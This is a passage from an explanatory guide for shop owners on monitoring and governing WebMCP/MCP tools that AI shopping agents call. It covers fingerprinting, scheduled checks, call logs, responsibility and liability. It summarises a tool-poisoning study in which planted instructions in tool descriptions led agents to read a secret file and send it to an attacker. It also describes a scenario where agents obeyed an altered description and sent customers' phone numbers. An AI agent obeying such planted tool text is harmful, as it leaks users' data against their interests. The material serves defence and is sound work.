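| Content Security Policy | Likely to break other features | Depends on the proxy respecting it | Blocks the whole script | Can block the whole frame | Unreliable |
| Integrity hash | Impractical for files the platform updates | Little use, as the proxy controls the tag and the file | Works for files that don't change | Doesn't cover the framed page | No effect |
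| Server checks | The platform has to make them | Work for requests to the shop's server | Work for requests to the shop's server | Work for requests to the shop's server | Work for requests to the shop's server |
| Agent's safeguards | Vary by agent | Vary by agent | Vary by agent | ChatGPT doesn't support tools that come only from frames | Vary by agent |

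## How should a site monitor tool changes, and who should answer for them?

A site's list of approved tools can go out of date even if the site's own developers change nothing. On 5 August 2026, Shopify announced ten tools for its merchants' shops. By late November, Shopify's reference page listed seventeen, including tools that update a checkout and place an order.

| Change between August and November | Number | Tools |
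|---|---|---|
| Same name in both lists | 9 | `search_catalog`, `browse_store`, `get_product`, `show_variant`, `get_cart`, `update_cart`, `cancel_cart`, `proceed_to_checkout`, `manage_orders` |
| No longer listed | 1 | `search_shop_policies_and_faqs` |
| New, for the cart and store information | 3 | `create_cart`, `ask_business`, `get_ucp_profile` |
| New, for the checkout | 5 | `get_checkout`, `update_checkout`, `complete_checkout`, `navigate_checkout`, `navigate_to_storefront` |

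The table compares two documents, not two captured pages, so it doesn't show when any particular shop's tools changed. Part of the increase comes from how Shopify arranged its documentation. On 24 October, Shopify's reference page still listed the original ten tools and sent readers to a separate page for the checkout tools, which were introduced in September.

An owner who compared only tool names would miss a change to `update_cart`. In October, Shopify described it as a tool for adding items, removing items or changing quantities. By late November, it replaced the whole cart, so a request that used to add a hat would now also remove everything else in it.

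### Save a baseline and fingerprint each tool

To catch changes like these, an owner needs a baseline, a saved copy of every approved tool. Most of it comes from the first inventory. Each entry should also record who approved the tool and when, why it was kept, and the page and account on which it appeared.

Narajala and Habler (2025), in *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend that security, privacy, legal and business staff approve each MCP tool and review it periodically. The lamp shop from the audit doesn't need a committee, but a yearly review would find tools that nobody uses any more.

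A monitor can then compare each tool with its baseline by computing a fingerprint, a hash that changes if any part of the definition changes. This code covers the name, description, input schema and annotations:

```js
const sortKeys = value =>
  Array.isArray(value) ? value.map(sortKeys)
  : value && typeof value === 'object'
    ? Object.fromEntries(Object.keys(value).sort()
        .map(key => [key, sortKeys(value[key])]))
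    : value;

async function fingerprint({ name, description, inputSchema, annotations }) {
  const text = JSON.stringify(
    sortKeys({ name, description, inputSchema, annotations }));
  const hash = await crypto.subtle.digest(
    'SHA-256', new TextEncoder().encode(text));
  return Array.from(new Uint8Array(hash),
    byte => byte.toString(16).padStart(2, '0')).join('');
}
```

The `sortKeys` function puts the fields in a fixed order, so a supplier can reorder them without triggering an alarm. The owner should keep the full definition as well as the hash, because the hash shows that something changed but not what.

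The monitor has to prepare the text the same way every time before hashing it. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared stored fingerprints of MCP server descriptions with newly computed ones. The original program had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the new one hadn't, which caused 34 false alarms in a set of 781.

A browser update can also cause false alarms. The list that Klepper and Beaufort print from `getTools()` includes the `debugging` annotation, which arrived in Chrome 156, so a baseline from Chrome 155 might not match any tool in the newer version. Saving the browser's version with each baseline makes these false alarms easy to recognise.

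### Check the code separately

Because `getTools()` doesn't return a tool's code, the definition's fingerprint stays the same when only the code changes. The lamp shop's `check_bulb_fit` could start sending every question to an advertiser while its name, description, schema and annotations stayed as the shop approved them.

The monitor should therefore also keep a fingerprint of the script that registered the tool. It can find the script's address in the stack trace that Chrome DevTools provides at registration, then hash the file. A form tool may have no such script, so the monitor should hash the form's HTML instead, including the `toolautosubmit` attribute.

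Comparing the two fingerprints helps a developer decide where to look:

| Definition | Registering script | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | The text came from elsewhere, such as an MCP server or a supplier's settings |
| Unchanged | Changed | Someone changed the tool's code or another part of the same file |
| Changed | Changed | The site or supplier released a new version |
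| Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing changed in the page, but a server behind the tool may have changed |

If the site packs all its code into one file, monitoring the script's fingerprint will set off many alarms over harmless changes, because a new home page banner changes the fingerprint of `app.js` just as a new refund tool does. The shop can compare each change with its release records and investigate only those with no matching release.

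The last row of the table is the hardest to monitor. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that load code while running, so their behaviour changes without a new package. Fixing the version doesn't guarantee constant results either. In *ProbeID* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools began to give different answers, even though the researchers kept the servers' versions fixed.

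Chen and colleagues propose testing a tool's behavior as well as checking its definition. When the owner approves a tool, a program saves the tool's responses to a set of sample requests. Later, the program repeats a random selection of those requests and compares the new responses with the saved ones, ignoring details such as timestamps that change every time. In a trial with an agent, this check reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 to 9 out of 16.

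The lamp shop could do this with `check_bulb_fit`, because the right bulb for a given lamp rarely changes. It shouldn't do it with `create_return_label` on the live site, where every test would cost postage. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to the method. If `check_bulb_fit` gave the right answer but also copied the question to an advertiser, the comparison would not reveal the copying.

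### Visit the pages on a schedule

A scheduled program can repeat the audit's visits every night and after each release, and alert someone to any tool that is new, missing or changed.

Bharti's results suggest that it would work poorly for an owner to concentrate on the suppliers that change their tools most often. Over 89 days of records from the official MCP registry, an average of 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes found only about 20% of the known servers that later changed their descriptions. Most of the others had no history of description changes, and new servers had no history at all. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes and checking the whole catalogue regularly.

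The registry's descriptions are short summaries of whole servers, so the 3.3% doesn't predict how often a shop's tools will change. The advice still makes sense for a shop, which can easily check forty tools every night.

#### Tools that only some visitors see

A scheduled visit can miss a tool that appears only for some visitors. Suppose a supplier is testing a new tool on a random 1% of page loads and the monitor loads twenty pages a day. The monitor has about a 24% chance of missing the tool for a whole week. If the supplier shows the tool only to customers in Germany, or an attacker hides it from the addresses that automated browsers use, extra visits from the same computer won't help.

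Customers' browsers can fill some of this gap. A page can listen for the `toolchange` event and send the current fingerprints to the shop's server:

```js
async function reportTools() {
  const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
  const prints = await Promise.all(tools.map(fingerprint));
  navigator.sendBeacon('/tool-report', JSON.stringify(prints));
}

if (document.modelContext) {
  document.modelContext.addEventListener('toolchange', reportTools);
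  reportTools();
}
```

A fuller version of the script would also send the tool's definition, so that the developer can look up what an unrecognised fingerprint refers to. If an unfamiliar tool appears for only one customer, it probably comes from a browser extension, as `find_coupon` did, but if it starts appearing for hundreds of customers an hour after a supplier's update, it probably comes from the supplier.

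These reports can help find mistakes but not stop a determined attacker, because a hostile script in the page can block or falsify them. They can also miss a tool that a script adds and then removes before the page reads the list. Chrome's debugging protocol avoids this second problem in a test browser by sending each tool's definition when a script adds it.

### Log the calls

When a customer complains about a call, the shop needs to know which tool the agent used and how the shop defined it that day. A useful log entry might look like this:

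```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T14:02:11Z",
  "account": "c-5518",
  "tool": "create_return_label",
  "definition": "9f2c41…",
  "call": "b71e08…",
  "result": "label created"
}
```

The `definition` value is the fingerprint, which identifies the description and schema in the shop's archive. The `call` value is a unique number that lets the developer group the requests from one tool call. The shop's own tools can add these details to the requests they send. Cloudflare's bridge already includes the tool's name in each request to the MCP server, so the contractor can log it there.

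The tool's name in a request is evidence but not proof, because any script in the page can send a false name. Shopify merchants may have even less evidence, because an agent's cart changes behave like the shopper's, and an app that records them may not be able to distinguish them from the shopper's.

In March, W3C's WebMCP group agreed that the page should receive events called `toolactivated` and `toolcanceled`, which a site could use to record when an agent starts or abandons a form tool. But Lee and colleagues found that if the page changes while a tool is still waiting for a reply, their monitor may not be able to identify which tool caused the change.

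A shop may also need old definitions in a dispute. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how well merchants' sites work for shopping agents, notes that a dispute can depend on what the agent was shown and what it accepted. The shop should therefore keep its archive and call log for at least as long as customers can dispute a payment, and leave card numbers and unnecessary personal details out of both.

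### Why a text scanner isn't enough

An owner could also scan each new description for suspicious instructions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026) reported how well such a scanner worked against tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's text.

Their main experiment combined 18 models and 45 attacks with eleven frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and with a direct connection to the model. In each run, the agent received an ordinary task and could use tools from an honest MCP server and a malicious one. The malicious server's text contained instructions for the agent, such as to read a file containing a planted secret and send it to the researchers.

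Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a result. A run counted as a success if the agent made a call aimed at the researchers' server or the planted secret, whether or not the secret arrived. The secret arrived in 12.1% of the successful attacks. That figure is low partly because many of the malicious tools only recorded the call, whereas a real attacker's tools would send the data.

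The model mattered far more than the framework. The success rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve set-ups averaged between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions, but Pydantic AI did better than most, at 16.6%, because it rejected tools with duplicate names.

The researchers' scanner looked for encoded text, descriptions of more than 500 characters and phrases that resemble instructions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool, as a shop might when it tells agents to read the cart before changing it. The scanner missed attacks written in another language or phrased as company policy, and it couldn't catch those that arrived in a tool's answer.

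Using several scanners doesn't give a clear answer either. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code for agents. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner. The scanners looked for different things, so their disagreement doesn't mean that two of them were wrong.

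Shaikh and Montaruli recommend change detection. An agent's software would store a hash of each tool's description and schema when it first encounters them, then alert the user or reject the tool if the hash later changes. They didn't test how well this works. It should catch a description altered after approval, but not one that was already malicious when the owner approved it, so a person still has to read the description before approving it.

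#### How far the results apply to web pages

The results for the scanner should carry over fairly well to WebMCP tools, because agents read the same kinds of text in them. They are most relevant to a site with a bridge, because the bridge copies descriptions directly from an MCP server.

The success rates transfer less well to web pages. The study's agents could read local files and send web requests, but an agent shopping for lamps may be unable to do either and may ask its user before sending an address. Fourteen of the attacks also reused a legitimate tool's name, and WebMCP doesn't allow two tools on a page to share a name. A web page is more dangerous in one respect, because a malicious script can add a tool during the visit, while the study's attacker needed the user to connect a malicious server beforehand.

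### Who should do what

Several software makers have declined responsibility for poisoned tools. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The framework maker LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The MCP software team assigned responsibility to the application that runs the agent. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, the maker of Haystack, expected users to vet them.

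These replies have some merit, because a general-purpose library can't determine whether a lamp shop wants customers' agents to issue refunds. But a library can detect that a tool's description has changed since the day before, and that check won't happen if every company leaves it to another.

A sensible division gives each job to the party that can actually do it:

| Job | Site owner | Platform | Edge provider | Agent maker |
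|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approve each tool and record why | Ask merchants before adding a tool that spends money or changes accounts | Show every tool in a pack before an administrator turns it on | Ask the user before a payment or other serious action |
| Notice of change | Name a person to receive notices | Publish old and new definitions before the change | Report changes to the bridge and to the tools it copies | Explain changes in how the agent uses tools and labels |
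| Incident response | Remove the tool, save the logs and contact affected customers | Fix or withdraw the tool in every shop | Withdraw a faulty bridge or pack | Block the tool and keep a record of what the user approved |
| Power to switch off | Use it for any tool on the site | Offer merchants a switch for each tool | Offer a switch for each tool, as well as each pack | Let users turn off site tools |

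The table gives platforms more responsibility than owners who hire their own developers might expect, because the argument for turning tools on by default is that it spares small shops technical work, and reviewing a tool that places orders is technical work. Platforms can keep approvals manageable by requesting them only for tools with serious effects.

Shopify already controls agents in this way. According to its developer documentation, an agent that uses UCP directly needs Shopify's permission to complete a checkout within the agent. A switch would give merchants a similar choice over agents that visit their shops.

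Notices of tool changes need to describe exactly what will happen. Shopify's changelog announced that two cart tools on its MCP server would "no longer be supported" after 31 August. In the forum post *After Aug 31, will the deprecated Storefront MCP cart tools stop responding*, a developer asked whether calls would fail or the tools would keep working without fixes. The developer's software stored tool requests and used them later, so the developer needed to know whether the date was a hard deadline.

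Advance notice isn't always possible. If Cloudflare found that its bridge was leaking addresses, it should fix the bridge immediately and explain afterwards. Requiring a week's warning for every change would leave customers exposed for that week.

Agent makers can add a check that a site can't. Lee and colleagues recommend that an agent confirm, just before each call, that the tool's identity, owner, schema and annotations haven't changed since it made its plan. This would protect customers from changes made between the shop's scheduled scans.

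#### An alert at the lamp shop

Suppose the lamp shop's monitor detects that the description of `order_status` now contains an instruction for agents to include the customer's phone number. The bridge script hasn't changed, so the text probably came from the MCP server. The developer turns off the Site MCP Server pack, saves both versions of the description and calls the contractor.

The contractor explains that staff wanted phone numbers to speed up their own enquiries and that nobody had thought about customers' agents. The contractor restores the old wording, and the developer turns the pack back on. According to the shop's call log, eleven customers' agents sent a phone number while the new wording was live, so the shop deletes the numbers and tells the customers. Because the switch covers the whole pack, customers also lost the stock checker for an afternoon.

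### Payment-card rules as a model

Online shops already follow rules for monitoring code that other companies write. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle card payments, has two requirements that cover scripts on payment pages. Both became mandatory after 31 March 2025.

Under PCI DSS Requirement 6.4.3, as quoted by the payment processor Adyen, a business must confirm that each script is authorised, assure its integrity, and keep an inventory with a written reason for each script. Requirement 11.6.1, as described in cside's *PCI DSS Requirement 11.6.1 Explained* (2026), requires the business to detect changes to the headers and scripts that the customer's browser receives. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model*, which cites version 4.0.1 of the standard, gives the minimum frequency for these checks as once a week unless a risk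 analysis sets another.

Much of this would also work for tools. Writing down a reason for each tool would have led the lamp shop to question `issue_refund`. Checking what the browser receives also catches code that an edge proxy adds after the page leaves the origin server.

But a shop could meet both requirements and still miss a dangerous change to a tool. When the contractor rewrote `order_status`, neither the page's headers nor its scripts changed, so a system that watched only those would have sent no alert. It could also miss a form tool that Fastly's program relabelled in the HTML. And because the requirements cover payment pages, they wouldn't apply to a tool on a product page.

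The standard also divides responsibility. Under version 4.0, in a copy published by Securitm, a payment processor is responsible for the scripts inside its embedded payment form, even though the form appears on the merchant's page. This works because the form is in a frame that the merchant can't change. Shopify's tools run in the merchant's own page, so the same rule would make the merchant responsible for code that only Shopify can fix. For tools, it would be better to assign responsibility by who controls the code than by where it sits in the page.

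Edge providers add scripts to pages and also sell monitoring. Cloudflare, for example, offers alerts when scripts, connections or cookies on a payment page change. A customer that also uses Cloudflare's WebMCP service should test whether those alerts cover the bridge, or use another company's monitor.

### Who pays for a wrong call?

If a customer asks for one lamp and a faulty tool leads the agent to order ten, the shop may well bear the loss first. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a card company can often reverse such a purchase through a chargeback if the customer believes the agent exceeded its authority. A chargeback normally takes the money back from the merchant.

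The same is likely on Shopify, even though Shopify wrote the tools. Its guide to agent purchases states that "the merchant always remains the merchant of record", meaning the seller responsible for the transaction. That status means the merchant deals with the customer, but it doesn't determine whether the merchant can then recover the money from Shopify or the agent's maker.

Shopify's reference page for the tools doesn't address that question. A merchant would have to check its general contract with each supplier, especially any limit on the supplier's liability, and the law where the merchant trades. Liability under the contracts may differ for a faulty tool, an interrupted service and a leak of personal data.

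In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a passenger. This early ruling suggests that a company can't easily avoid responsibility for what its software tells customers. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) cites the decision as a sign of the liabilities companies may face when they hand tasks to agents. A shop whose `ask_business` tool repeats an old returns policy could face a similar claim. But the chatbot was the airline's own, so the ruling doesn't settle how a shop should share a loss with the outside company that wrote its tool.

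*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding responsible whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Under its proposed rules, which are not law, an agent's provider would answer for actions beyond what the user authorised and for failing to keep required logs. The platform the agent visits would answer for careless authentication or interface security, and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. An outside tool author doesn't clearly fit any of these three roles.

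The principle settles simple cases. If the contractor's update made `create_return_label` charge the shop twice, the contractor should pay. If an agent skipped a confirmation that its user had asked for, the agent's maker should pay. The principle is harder to apply if the contractor forgot to label the tool as consequential, the agent therefore treated it as inconsequential, and the shop had set no limit on postage. Any of the three could have prevented the loss, and neither the proposal nor the Air Canada ruling gives a formula for dividing it.

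The lamp shop can settle part of this in advance by agreeing with its contractor on who pays if a tool changes without notice. It is unlikely to get such a clause from Cloudflare, and it may have no contract with the company that makes a customer's agent.
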